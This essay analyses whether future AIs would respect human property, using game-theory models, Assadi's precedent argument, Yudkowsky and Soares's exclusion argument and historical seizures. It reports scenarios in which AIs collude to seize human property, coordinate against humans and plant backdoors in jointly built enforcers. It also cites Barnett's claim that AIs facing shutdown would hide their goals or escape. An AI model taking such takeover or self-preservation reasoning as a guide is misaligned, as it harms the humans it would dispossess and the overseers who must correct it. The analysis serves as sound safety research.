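But this does not give the players a reason to include someone who is always inactive. Eriksson argues that they could do better still by sharing with everyone except people who will never contribute, since the same total would be split among fewer people. They would need to be able to identify those people, which she thinks is usually easy in the case of severe and permanent disability. AIs could probably tell a human from another AI easily.

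### The game in numbers

A simpler version of Vanderschraaf's answer makes its strength and its weakness easier to see. Suppose a group of AIs trade with one another, and each gains *b* a year from the others' cooperation. Their rule also requires each AI to help weak humans at a cost of *c* a year, for example by giving them food or by continuing to pay rent for land it could have seized. Each AI values a gain next year at *d* times the same gain this year, with *d* less than 1. If any AI refuses to help the humans, all cooperation ends from the following year.

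An AI that refuses saves *c* this year. In every later year it loses *b* − *c*, which is what it would have gained under the rule. Seen from today, those losses add up to *d*(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *d*). Refusing does not pay as long as

*c* ≤ *d*(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *d*), which simplifies to *c* ≤ *d* × *b*.

Let *b* be 10, *c* be 1 and *d* be 0.9. An AI that refuses to help saves 1 now and loses 9 in each later year. It counts next year's loss as 8.1, the following year's as 7.29, and so on, for a total of 81. The rule is therefore self-enforcing, and would remain so until the cost of helping reached 9. The humans play no part in enforcing it, because an AI helps them to avoid losing the cooperation of other AIs.

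If one AI cheated a human, the others may seem unlikely to give up all their trade in response, since they would lose as much as the offender. Sugden has a model in which punishing an offender saves the others money. He based it on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers took up a collection for any colleague who was sick. In the model, a worker who doesn't pay into a collection loses his good standing, and the others pay nothing towards him when he falls ill. He regains his standing by contributing again.

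The group could also include a few people who can never pay but always keep their good standing. A worker who skips a collection for one of them loses his own cover. Sugden agrees with Vanderschraaf that this rule can sustain itself as long as there are not too many people who can never pay.

But the same reasoning also supports rules that leave humans unprotected. The AIs could cooperate with one another and ignore the humans, and each would then gain 10 a year instead of 9. An AI that cheated another AI would lose 10 in every later year, worth 90 today, so cheating would be worthwhile only if it brought in more than 90. An AI that began helping humans on its own would lose 1 a year and get nothing back. The AIs could even have a rule that each must spend 1 a year vandalising human property, and punish any AI that refused by ending cooperation.

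| Rule among the AIs | Yearly gain for each AI | Later losses if cooperation ends, valued today |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate and help humans | 9 | 81 |
| Cooperate and ignore humans | 10 | 90 |
| Cooperate and vandalise human property | 9 | 81 |

All three rules are self-enforcing. The *folk theorem*, a general result in game theory, shows that patient players who expect to keep meeting can sustain almost any pattern of behavior that leaves each of them better off than if cooperation broke down. Eriksson makes the same complaint about Vanderschraaf's model, objecting that self-interested agents can keep up almost any rule with the right punishments, and that Vanderschraaf does not explain why they would choose punishments that force them to share. Vanderschraaf claims only that such agents can agree to share equally, not that they will.

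### What could select the protective rule?

The philosopher Chad Van Schoelandt distinguishes three complaints that critics often conflate: that a system of mutual advantage cannot protect the weak, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably would not protect them. He thinks Vanderschraaf's model answers the first, but concedes that nobody can offer a guarantee. How likely protection is depends on the circumstances, and he regards this as the promising question for further research.

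For the retirement argument, this means that AIs could meet their need for property rules among themselves with rules that either protect human property or ignore it. They would need another reason to choose the protective rules. One possible reason is a contributor's fear of becoming weak one day.

Sugden suggests that people may also stretch a custom of mutual aid to cover those who can't return the help. He denies that the strong and the weak benefit each other in these models, since two farmers who help with each other's harvests would never make such a bargain with someone who could help neither of them. But once the custom exists, it is a small step from "everyone who isn't sick should contribute" to "everyone who isn't sick should contribute if they can", and people may take that step out of habit or because refusing would be inhumane. Self-interest can then keep the wider rule going.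 Eriksson suggests a similar history for human feelings about sharing. Over evolutionary time, working out who was permanently weak and who was only temporarily ill may not have been worth the trouble.

The starting point also matters. If AIs inherit a legal system that already protects human owners, no single AI gains by breaking the protective rule, because it would save 1 and lose 81. The AIs would have to drop the rule together, and they would gain more by doing so if humans owned more. If respecting human property cost each AI 5 a year instead of 1, the rule would still hold against any AI acting alone, because the limit is 9. But dropping it together would raise each AI's yearly gain from 5 to 10.

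## Why might AIs fear that seizing human property would endanger their own?

AIs would each save money every year by dropping the rule that protects human owners. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that they would still have a selfish reason to keep it. According to this *precedent argument*, AIs would spare human property because, once they had seized it, each would have to worry that its own could be next.

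Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI developers. His argument also covers people who own property but whose work nobody wants, whereas Salib and Goldstein's relies on AIs wanting to buy human labor.

### Why nobody seizes Alaska

Assadi puts the wealth of Alaska, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could take it, since they have enough votes to pass a constitutional amendment stripping Alaskans of all their rights and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but mainly because seizing the wealth would damage trust in property elsewhere. A restaurant owner in Ohio would worry that her state was next, and might stop cleaning the floors of a business she expected to lose. Even people who kept everything they owned would find less to buy.

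Each person would also gain little, since $1 trillion divided among the roughly 340 million people in the other states is about $3,000 each. Someone who owned $100,000 would lose on average if the deal added more than 3 percentage points to her chance of losing everything.

Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, debated this with Assadi in the February 2026 episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He pointed out that Alaskans do useful work, own guns, and are much like other Americans, so someone in Ohio can easily imagine being in their place. Humans who produced nothing would have none of these protections among far more capable AIs.

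Assadi does not expect AIs to share any human feeling for property, and he doubts that people are born with one. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on hunter-gatherers, who expect a good hunter to share his kill and may ridicule, shun or eventually murder one who refuses. In Assadi's view, people respect property because it helps them coordinate, and AIs would have the same need. But the example also counts against him, because it shows that a group can make nearly the opposite of private property self-enforcing too, at least on a small scale, by punishing people who don't share.

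### Every AI may be useless one day

Assadi imagines three kinds of AI to explain why an AI might see itself in the humans' position. Types A, B and C, from weakest to strongest, all do useful work. Humans are weaker than all three and do no useful work. If the AIs seize human property, type A will notice that it is now at the bottom.

Filan replied that the A type would have little to worry about while it was still useful, because the others could remove only those who produced nothing. Assadi answered that the A type will probably stop being useful too, when newer AIs can do its work better. It will then have savings and nothing to sell, so a rule that takes property from the useless would hurt it as well.

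So the AIs protect human owners to keep their own property safe when they become outdated. This avoids the difficulty with theories of mutual advantage, because the humans don't have to punish anyone or offer anything in return.

### When is it worth refraining?

Suppose that an AI would gain *h* as its share of a joint seizure of human property. It owns property worth *W*, and it will become obsolete with probability *q*. If it does, the seizure will have added *p* to the chance that it then loses everything it owns. By joining in, the AI gains *h* now and expects to lose *q* × *p* × *W* later, so it refrains when

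*q* × *p* × *W* > *h*.

Let *W* be 100, *h* be 5 and *q* be 0.5. If the seizure adds 20 percentage points to the risk, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, and the AI does better by refraining. If it adds only 4 points, the expected loss is 2, and the AI joins the seizure. The expected loss equals *h* when *p* is 10 percentage points. If *h* is 0.5, the AI refrains as long as *p* exceeds 1 point.

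On this argument, humans are therefore safer when they own a smaller share of the world's wealth. If they keep the same land and stocks while the AIs grow ten times richer, each AI has as much to gain from a seizure as before but ten times as much to lose. The humans Hanson describes, whose investments grow as fast as the economy, would get richer without this extra protection.

The added risk *p* is the hardest number to estimate. It includes only the danger that the seizure itself creates, so it is small if obsolete AIs would lose their property anyway or if later AIs would ignore what earlier ones had done.

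The AI may also care less about losses that come later. If it expects to become obsolete in ten years and discounts losses by 10 percent for each year of delay, then a loss of 100 at that point counts as only 35 today. The AI would then refrain only if *p* exceeded 29 percent. But if its savings grew by about 11 percent a year, that growth would cancel the discount.

*W* may also be small, because competition from cheap copies would hold down AI wages as well as human wages. An AI that earned just enough to pay for its electricity would have no savings to protect. The argument works best for AIs that own something scarce or do work that others can't easily copy.

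An AI acting alone has less reason not to steal than AIs acting together. Suppose there are 1,000 AIs like the one above, and one of them takes property worth 5 from a woman. A single theft might add only 0.1 percentage points to everyone's risk, so the thief gains 5 and expects to lose 0.05. But all 1,000 AIs bear that expected loss, for a total of 50. The others would have good reason to stop the thief or make it return the property, provided they noticed the theft and enforcement was worth its cost.

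### What if AIs never become obsolete?

Assadi considered that AIs might keep getting upgrades instead of becoming obsolete, which would lower *q*. If *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the AI that could gain 5 expects to lose at most 5, even if the seizure makes its later ruin certain, so it no longer has this reason to refrain. With a gain of 0.5, it would still refrain if *p* were above 10 percent.

Assadi responded by asking why people could not be upgraded too, for example as digital copies of their brains. Filan thought this would be harder, because brains did not evolve to be updated, while developers can record how they trained an AI and could design it to be easy to improve. Assadi replied that upgrading people only has to be feasible, not as cheap as upgrading AIs. But people who could keep up would have work to sell, so they would not need the precedent argument. Those who were not upgraded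 would still depend on AIs that no longer feared becoming obsolete. Developers have usually replaced old models with new ones so far, which suggests that *q* is high, but today's models own nothing and have no say in whether they are replaced.

Filan also imagined that progress might end once AIs had got every possible improvement out of each atom of matter. Assadi thought this was far off, and added that economies also change for social reasons, such as companies finding better ways to manage people or fashions changing. The AIs best at making one kind of children's bracelet may not be best at making the kind that replaces it. He also suggested that AIs might want to stop working and enjoy their money, though he did not want to rest the argument on that.

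If AIs knew when progress would end, they would lose their reason to respect human property before then. The last generation of AIs would have no successors to fear, so it could seize the property of everyone weaker. The generation before it would foresee this and expect to lose its savings however well it treated humans, so it would have no reason to hold back either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation. As with trade between humans and AIs, uncertainty about the end would help, since an AI that thinks its successors might have successors has some reason to care about the example it sets.

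### Could the weaker AIs strike?

Assadi thinks that even AIs confident they would always be the best would have to consider the AIs that work for them or trade with them. Filan gives an example in which the strongest AIs do 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 percent and humans do none. If the strongest AIs seized human property, the weaker ones might strike or refuse to work for the same pay, because they could no longer count on keeping what they earned.

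A small rise in pay could be enough to deter the seizure. Suppose the strongest AIs pay the weaker ones a total of 40 a year, and value a gain next year at 0.9 times the same gain this year. For them, an extra cost of 1 in every later year is equivalent to a cost of 9 today. If all human property is worth 5, a pay rise of more than about 1.4 percent makes the seizure unprofitable. If it is worth 100, the seizure remains profitable unless pay rises by more than about 28 percent.

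The weaker AIs would need some bargaining power to get the wage rise. If thousands of them competed for each job, one that asked for more would lose its place to another that was just as worried but accepted the old wage.

Filan's main objection was that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. By contrast, if the rest of the United States conquered Alaska, he and Assadi could not create copies of themselves to live there. The strongest AIs would therefore gain more from robbing weaker AIs than from robbing humans, and that gain might outweigh the losses from a strike.

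Assadi replied that computers are much easier to wreck than land. AIs that knew an attack was coming could destroy the data center they ran on, leaving nothing to steal. Filan thought people would protect computers better as the machines became more valuable. Assadi answered that people probably put less effort into protecting the average computer than they used to, since early machines sat in locked rooms and he has often dropped his own. Both treated the question as open. Modern data centers are a better comparison than laptops, though, and their owners guard them.

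Assadi also pointed out that using a very large AI for a simple, repetitive job is wasteful. If the economy always needs small models for such work, the strongest AIs would have to replace any they destroyed. But this need would protect small models only as a type, not the particular AIs that had savings to lose.

### One seizure might set off others

Filan also worried about a chain reaction, in which one AI seizes human property and the others then have less reason to hold back. In the formula, the first seizure does most of the damage to trust, so a further one adds less to *p*. Even if each AI had only a 0.5 percent chance of doing this, independent of the others, at least one seizure would be about 39 percent likely with 100 AIs and over 99 percent likely with 1,000.

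Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but answered that AIs might police one another, since a seizure would threaten the whole system. How well that worked would depend on the size of the offender. A thousand AIs could probably deal with one thief, but if the strongest group stole, the others might only be able to respond by going on strike.

### What happened under War Communism?

Assadi's main historical evidence comes from Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and tried to eliminate private trade. According to Assadi, industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd (now St Petersburg) lost almost 60 percent of their people.

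Economic historians agree that the collapse of Russia's economy was very deep. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) estimates Russia's national income from 1913 to 1928 and finds that the economy did somewhat better in the First World War than earlier scholars had thought, and correspondingly worse in the Civil War. Productivity and output were already falling sharply in 1917, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, so the slump began before the Bolsheviks seized any property, but much of the fall came afterwards.

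Seizure was not the only cause. The Trotskyist writer Tony Cliff stresses that the factories of Petrograd and Tula needed coal from the Donets Basin and iron from the Urals and Ukraine, and that the fighting often cut off these supplies. The Bolsheviks lost the Urals from the summer of 1918 to the summer of 1919. A lack of coal would stop a factory under either state or private ownership. But Markevich and Harrison, writing on the economics site VoxEU, doubt that the Civil War is a sufficient explanation, partly because the fighting was sporadic and did not reach every region at once.

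The collapse may also have caused some of the seizures. Some historians see War Communism as an emergency response to war and shortage, while others see it as an attempt to put Marxist ideas into practice. Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Utopia* points out that the decrees nationalising the banks and the merchant fleet came in January and February 1918, before the Civil War is usually said to have begun. *War Communism*, an article in *Slavic Review*, argues from Lenin's own writings that the policy came from Marxist aims. In support of the emergency view, Lars Lih traces the policy to wartime controls that several countries, including Germany and the Russian Empire, adopted between 1914 and 1918. Both explanations could be partly right, since a government may seize banks out of conviction and grain because its cities are hungry.

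Farming shows the effect of seizure most clearly. Russian farmers sowed over 224 million acres a year before the First World War and 158 million in 1921, according to FEE, a free-market advocacy group. A peasant who expects soldiers to take his surplus has little reason to grow more than he needs, though the wars had also taken men and horses from the farms. Output fell further than the sown area, from 69 million tons to 31 million, so the yield per acre must have fallen too. The harvest failed in 1921, and more than five million people may have died early from hunger and disease around that time.

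So seizure probably did a great deal of damage, but mostly when it took things from people who were still working. The precedent argument depends on workers also being frightened when someone takes property from people who don't work. Russia offers a rough test. In 1921 Lenin's government replaced grain seizures with a tax and let peasants sell the rest of their crop. Farming and trade revived, even though the government did not return the landlords' estates or give the large factories back to their shareholders. Markevich and Harrison find that the country had not fully made up its losses by 1928. Lingering distrust may be one reason, and the deaths and destruction may be another. The peasants apparently could work without the landlords getting anything back, as long as they felt their own harvest was safe.

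Later events gave more support to Assadi's view. From 1929 Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms, and they lost both their own land and the land they had taken from the landlords. The seizures spread to those who had gained from the first round, as the argument implies. But this danger had not deterred the peasants from taking the estates, and it would deter AIs only if they foresaw it better than the peasants did.

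### Giving AIs something to lose

An AI that owns nothing has a *W* of zero, so under the formula it never has a reason to refrain from seizing human property. Assadi therefore wants AIs to have the right to earn wages and hold property. He would give this right only to AIs whose goals persist from one situation to another, and he thought current systems lacked such goals.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett makes a related proposal to give AIs the legal right to own property and make contracts. He expects that AI agents able to plan over long periods and with goals of their own will appear before any of them could take over the world. Their owners could modify them or shut them down at any time, so these agents would have reason to hide their goals or try to escape. With legal rights, they could pursue their goals openly. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible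 could earn money and buy them, and it would avoid crimes that might get it deactivated. Barnett would combine these rights with controls on what AIs can do, and would not grant an AI every right it asked for.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, also thinks that AIs need a stake in existing law, and compares them to working Americans who pay taxes that support retired strangers. The workers pay because it is easier than becoming outlaws or leaving the country, but they might do either if the tax rate were 99 percent. He expects AIs that work with human businesses to do better than those that go off alone, because at first humans own nearly all the factories, power contracts and computers.

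One commenter on Barnett's post compared letting AIs own property to handing burglars money so that they need not pick locks. The commenter argued that an AI allowed to own property would still look for ways to steal or evade taxes without getting caught, because it would then have even more. Barnett answered that people also have conflicting goals and mostly live in peace, because laws make crime a poor way to get what they want. The commenter thought this worked only because nearly all people want to fit in with their culture, a trait that powerful AIs might lack.

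The commenter also argued that if AIs did not care about humans, they could all gain by agreeing to wipe people out and divide their property. Because they would be very capable, they could presumably reach such an agreement. Legal rights would make each AI richer without making this deal impossible. The fear of precedent that Assadi describes is one answer, since it gives the AIs a reason to distrust the partners they would need for the deal.

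Another commenter, who works on controlling AIs that may have harmful goals, preferred to pay such AIs while guarding against misuse of their access. Barnett thought payment would mean little without legal rights, because an AI could not be sure it would ever be able to spend it. The commenter agreed that legal enforcement would help but thought Barnett overstated its importance, since people often make deals without being certain the other side will pay.

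Companies would also need a reason to build AIs that could keep their own wages. Assadi suggests that developers could train AIs that want to pay back the cost of creating them, or that the law could give developers a share of what their AIs earn. Filan objected that anyone who could make AIs hand over their wages could also make them safe in other ways, and would hardly need property rights for protection. Assadi agreed that this would be true if the method worked forever, but he expects the goals of later AIs to drift and wants the property system in place before then.

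Assadi guesses, without calculating from a model, that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. His biggest remaining worry is a single AI, or one tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and no longer needs anyone's trust.

### What would the other AIs conclude?

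Nearly everything in the formula depends on *p*, which depends on how the other AIs interpret the seizure. They might conclude that the useless lose their property, which would give every AI that expects to become obsolete reason to worry. They might instead conclude that humans lose their property, which would not give AIs the same reason to worry, because an AI can be sure it will never be human.

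Suppose the wider interpretation would add 40 percentage points to an obsolete AI's risk of losing everything, and the narrower one half a point. An AI with 100 to lose, a 50 percent chance of becoming obsolete and 5 to gain from seizing human property would refrain if it thought the wider interpretation at least 24 percent likely. With 0.5 to gain, it would refrain at just over 1 percent. So even a slight doubt about which interpretation other AIs will adopt can protect humans who own very little.

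Assadi illustrates how such doubt can arise with the case of Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the lines that begin "First they came". Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews, but he turned against the regime when it went after Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. He had thought of the victims as a religious group, while the regime was sorting people by ancestry. Similarly, an AI that helped rob humans could not be sure whether its partners had chosen their victims because they were human or because they were no longer worth the resources they used.

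## Could AIs keep property rights among themselves and drop humans?

According to the *exclusion argument*, AIs that robbed humans would have little to fear from one another, because they could respect one another's property while denying humans any. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments halt its development.

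### Eggs from a hen

Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure that there would be many independent AIs, but they expect humans to lose their property even if many AIs trade under common rules.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. His neighbours don't think he is a thief, and they will still lend him a ladder, because their rule against stealing never covered hens. Two AIs could likewise agree not to touch each other's things without a deal, and they wouldn't have to agree that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who couldn't put up much of a fight. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would much prefer this to pretending that some slow and stupid primates own nearly everything.

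If the other AIs saw seizing human property the way people see collecting eggs from hens, the seizure would add almost nothing to each AI's own risk, so even a small share would be worth taking.

People can keep a rule against theft among themselves while taking eggs from hens, but that rule never treated hens as owners. Neighbours would react differently if a man took eggs from a widow who had sold them in the village for forty years. AIs would start out under laws that recognise human property, so they would have to remove humans from a rule that already protects them. The hen example doesn't show that the members of a group can do this and go on trusting one another as before.

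### Reading one another's minds

People usually judge a partner's honesty by past conduct. A merchant who hears that a supplier cheated a stranger will check her next delivery more carefully. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might not have to rely on past conduct, because they might be able to inspect one another's minds. If that proved too hard, they might redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. Two AIs could also oversee the building of a third that both trusted. If both wanted water from the same river, for example, they could check every part of the new AI's design and then let it run the dam.

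Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could not take part in such deals, because people probably couldn't design a trustworthy mind or tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

Even imperfect mind inspection would weaken the precedent argument. The AI in the earlier example has 100 to lose, an even chance of becoming obsolete and 5 to gain from joining a seizure. Suppose joining would normally add 40 percentage points to its risk of losing the 100 if it became obsolete. Its expected loss is 20, so it refrains. If inspection removed nine-tenths of the added risk, its expected loss would fall to 2, and it would join. If it had only 0.5 to gain, it would refrain unless inspection removed more than 97.5 percent of the added risk.

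Assadi doubts that AIs would coordinate this well. He points out that fully rational parties can fail to reach deals that would benefit them all, contrary to what some writers expect, for two reasons. First, they know different things. If two AIs want to divide a stretch of human land, each may claim that it would win a fight over it but be unable to prove this without revealing how its weapons work. Second, a party may be unable to commit to how it will act in the future. An AI that promises today to leave its neighbour alone may have good reason to attack once it has doubled in size.

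Assadi also doubts that AIs could prove their honesty by showing each other their code. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and he thinks AIs can't understand even their own networks. He notes that one party could build a hidden back door into the enforcer that the AIs build together, which he calls a *treaty bot*, or that a weaker party might lack the skill to inspect it. He argues that if AIs still have to predict one another's behaviour from past behaviour, they still have to care what a seizure reveals about the AIs that carried it out.

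MIRI's own essay on the dangers of superhuman AI, *The Problem* (2025), supports him about present systems. It quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". But AIs that were far better researchers than people might learn to read such networks, or replace them with something easier to read. Nobody knows how hard that would be, so today's opaque systems are only weak evidence for either side.

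Even with perfect inspection, an AI can't inspect a mind that doesn't exist yet. An AI that expects to become obsolete in ten years has most to fear from AIs that nobody has built yet. Its best protection would be a say in how present AIs design their successors, but it could lose that say as it fell behind.

Humans might also be less shut out than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. On AXRP, Filan suggested that the next big advance in cooperation might come from accurately simulating other agents. Assadi agreed that this would be useful, for example to see whether a potential business partner would commit fraud in any of a thousand scenarios. He thought AIs could simulate humans too, by copying a brain or training a model on data about people. Simulating a human might cost much more than simulating an AI, but he thought it would be worth the expense when humans held a lot of capital.

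That would let AIs find out which humans keep their promises, but it would give them no reason to want promises from people who could only offer not to resist, if the AIs could overcome their resistance anyway.

### The city of the mice

Yudkowsky and Soares also ask readers to imagine a city whose laws put ordinary mice in charge. The mice make decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. The mice also own most of the city's property, which the residents must use for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that an arrangement so far out of balance would not last and that the mice would end up with little or no power, though they don't claim to know when the revolution would come or what the next government would look like.

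Rulers who lose the power to govern don't always lose all their property, though. British monarchs lost nearly all their political power over about three centuries. In 1760 George III gave up the income from most of the Crown's land in return for a fixed yearly payment, but his successors kept the Duchy of Lancaster, an estate now worth hundreds of millions of pounds. Parliament could vote to abolish the king's title to it but has not done so.

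The difference may be scale. The king owns a tiny part of Britain, while the mice own most of their city. On AXRP, Assadi said he expects AIs to end up with most property whatever people do, because they will earn more than humans and invest it. If so, humans would at first be like the mice, owning nearly everything, and later like the king, owning a small share. The most dangerous period would be when AIs were already strong enough to take human property and humans still had most of the world's wealth. It would be safer if AIs' holdings grew a long way before their military power did than if the power came first.

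### Who would side with whom?

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter expected a world of many competing AI firms. The commenter argued that a cat food company that tried to conquer the world instead of making cat food would lose its customers to rivals developing new flavours, and would face governments that specialised in preventing coups. The commenter accepted that AIs could have a property system that treated humans like farm animals, but thought it would be very hard to get there in small steps from today's law. They thought a property system would more likely include as many owners as possible, as Bitcoin does, because a wider system is more useful to everyone in it.

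This is a good reason to admit people who bring something to trade, but a weaker one to admit someone whose wealth the others could take. The woman who rents her plot to an AI for 10 a year spends the 10 on things that AIs make. If the AI seized the plot, it could spend the 10 itself, and the other AIs would sell as much as before.

Another commenter replied that groups able to cooperate have often ganged up on weaker ones. Everybody gains from rules against theft, but a group gains more by applying those rules only to its own members and robbing outsiders. To do this, it needs enough force and a marker, a visible difference that lets members act together against outsiders without turning on one another. The commenter gave American slavery as an example, where skin colour was the marker, and thought the line between AIs and humans was at least as clear.

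The first commenter answered that people rarely divide so neatly. White Germans fought white Englishmen, who were hardly different from them, and each side looked for allies among much more distant peoples. Lawyers and accountants could in theory write a contract that gave them all their clients' money, but they settle for charging high fees and keeping out competitors because that is safer and easier to organise. Another participant thought the comparison would be much less reassuring if the lawyers outnumbered everyone else by several million, thought faster and controlled the armies.

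Assadi makes a similar point about wars. Most divisions in the world, even natural ones, don't lead to war, and the wars that do happen seldom lead to extermination. He sees no reason why a war would pit AIs against humans. There could instead be several mixed alliances or, once humans mattered less, several alliances of AIs alone. He thinks denying AIs rights would make a united AI side more likely, because it would give all AIs the same grievance. He points to slave revolts, such as the one in Haiti, whose ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

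This argument is stronger against a war of all AIs on all humans than against AIs seizing human property. Two alliances of AIs could fight each other while each took the property of the humans in its own territory.

### A model of who gets dropped

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, makes the argument about alliances more exact. It models politics where no outside law protects the losers, as in Stalin's Politburo. Each member of a group has a fixed strength, and some members can drop the others if together they hold more than a set share of the group's total strength, such as half. Those who remain divide everything in proportion to their strength. Nobody can make a binding promise not to turn on an ally later, so before joining an alliance each member has to ask whether it would last.

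An alliance is stable if no smaller group within it could drop the other members and be stable itself. In the model, the alliance that forms is the stable one with a majority and the least total strength, because it gives each of its members the largest share.

Suppose three AIs, named by their strengths, are AI 3, AI 4 and AI 5, and an alliance needs more than half of the total strength to drop the others. No AI can do this alone, but any two can drop the third. If AI 3 and AI 4 dropped AI 5, AI 4 would then hold more than half of the remaining strength and would drop AI 3. AI 3 foresees this and refuses. The weaker AI in any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three stay together.

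If humans join with a strength of 0.1, the three AIs are still stable as a group and have an easy majority, so they can drop the humans and gain a little. The seizure stops there in this case. If two AIs turned on the third, they would then fight each other and the weaker would lose, so AI 3 knows it won't be next when the others rob humans.

If the humans have a strength of 1, they could form an alliance with AIs 3 and 4. The alliance has a total strength of 8, and AI 4 holds exactly half, so the humans and AI 3 together can stop it from dropping them. No pair is stable, so the alliance of three lasts. It holds a majority of the 13 units of strength overall, and it gives AI 4 a 50 percent share instead of the 31 percent it would get if everyone stayed. So these three drop AI 5, the strongest.

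| Strength of the humans | Who remains |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | AIs 3, 4 and 5 |
| 0.9 | AIs 3, 4 and 5 |
| 1 | Humans, AIs 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Humans, AIs 3 and 4 |

At a strength of 0.9, the humans are too weak to help AI 3 hold back AI 4, so they are no use as an ally, but at 1 they are just strong enough. Assadi's mixed alliances are possible in this model as long as humans are strong enough to help one AI hold back another. If all three AIs doubled in strength while the humans stayed at 1, the AIs would drop them.

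In the model, AIs can lose their property too. When members are nearly equal in strength and a majority rules, the stable group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each twice the one before plus one. A group of three is stable because a pair that robbed the third member would itself break up. A group of seven is stable because a majority needs at least four members, and groups of four, five or six would themselves break up. With 1,000 nearly equal AIs, the smallest stable group with a majority has 511 members, and it would rob the other 489. AIs that considered only strength would have no secure property even among themselves. To keep their own property safe while taking everyone else's, they would have to agree on whose property to protect and expect one another to keep to that agreement. Protecting all AIs but no humans is an obvious candidate.

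Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model leaves out three things that matter here:

- **Production.** The members divide a fixed amount, so they lose nothing by dropping a productive partner. If each AI also produced goods every year in proportion to its strength, the allies who dropped AI 5 would lose 5 units a year. Humans who did no work would not have this protection.
- **Precedent.** Members look ahead to later rounds, but they ask only who will be strong enough to drop whom. A seizure doesn't change what anyone expects of the others' honesty, and the precedent argument is about exactly that change.
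- **The cost of fighting.** Dropping a member costs next to nothing. If humans held property worth 1 and could destroy 2 before they lost, the AIs would do better to leave them alone. Assadi notes that weak groups have often made conquest expensive by insurgency. Filan added that the more valuable the AIs' possessions became, the more damage a weak attacker could do, unless the AIs also became much better at protecting them.

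Adding production to the analysis makes the AIs safer from one another, which strengthens the argument that they could exclude humans, while adding the losses from fighting favors humans. Precedent could support either side, depending on whether AIs that saw humans lose their property would expect the seizures to stop there. The best evidence on that comes from human societies that seized the property of a single identifiable group.

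### Three seizures from marked groups

Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII's government closed about 800 monasteries and other religious houses in England and Wales and took their land. Many of their titles were centuries old. The Crown soon sold much of the land to gentlemen, merchants and officials, who were confident enough in their new property to invest in it. In *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer (2021) found that places with more monastic land later had more textile mills and a larger share of people working outside farming. They think this happened because the monasteries had kept their land off the market. When the Catholic queen Mary I restored the Pope's authority in 1554, Parliament and the Pope's envoy let the buyers keep what they had bought.

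After seizing the monasteries, the Crown took the endowments of chantries in 1547, which paid priests to sing masses for the dead. It also pressed bishops to hand over manors. To pay for its wars, it put less silver in its coins from 1544, at the expense of anyone paid in them. It made no general attack on the estates of landowners outside the Church.

Virginia's 1705 law on servants and slaves protected the property of servants but not of slaves, though both groups were poor, did useful work and were under a master's control. Servants who worked for a fixed number of years could keep any goods or money they brought with them or lawfully acquired. The parish was to take any horses, cattle and hogs that belonged to slaves, sell them, and spend the proceeds on the poor.

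Slavery in the United States lasted another 160 years alongside strong property rights for white people. In 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved, with a market value of about $3 billion, and banks accepted them as security for loans. The economic historian Gavin Wright argues that slaveholders had less reason than northern farmers to build up towns and improve land, because most of their wealth was in people whom they could move. So white southerners did invest differently, but not because they expected to be enslaved themselves. The danger did spread to free Black people, whom an 1859 Arkansas law ordered to leave the state or face enslavement. Slaveholders suffered for the system only when they lost the Civil War, and with it their claim to own people.

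The third case is Nazi Germany. Jews had had equal legal rights in Germany since 1871, and they owned about 100,000 businesses in 1933. Well over half of these had closed or changed hands by mid-1938 because of boycotts, threats and forced sales, and the government forced out most of the rest soon afterwards. *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (Buchheim and Scherner, 2006) finds that other industrial companies mostly kept their property and a good deal of freedom over what to invest in.

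Robbing Jewish owners still had a cost. *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Kilian Huber, Volker Lindemann and Fabian Waldinger, 2021) studied large German companies that lost senior Jewish managers. The companies' share prices, dividends and returns fell and stayed lower for years, and the total loss in market value was about 1.8 percent of Germany's national income. The companies lost value because they had lost skilled people, which would not happen to AIs that took the property of humans who did no work.

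The Nazis also took property from people other than their first victims. In 1933 they seized the property of the trade unions and forced the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers, who was not Jewish, to hand over his patents and most of his company. They also confiscated the property of the steel magnate Fritz Thyssen, who had helped to finance the party, after he fled in 1939 in protest against the war.

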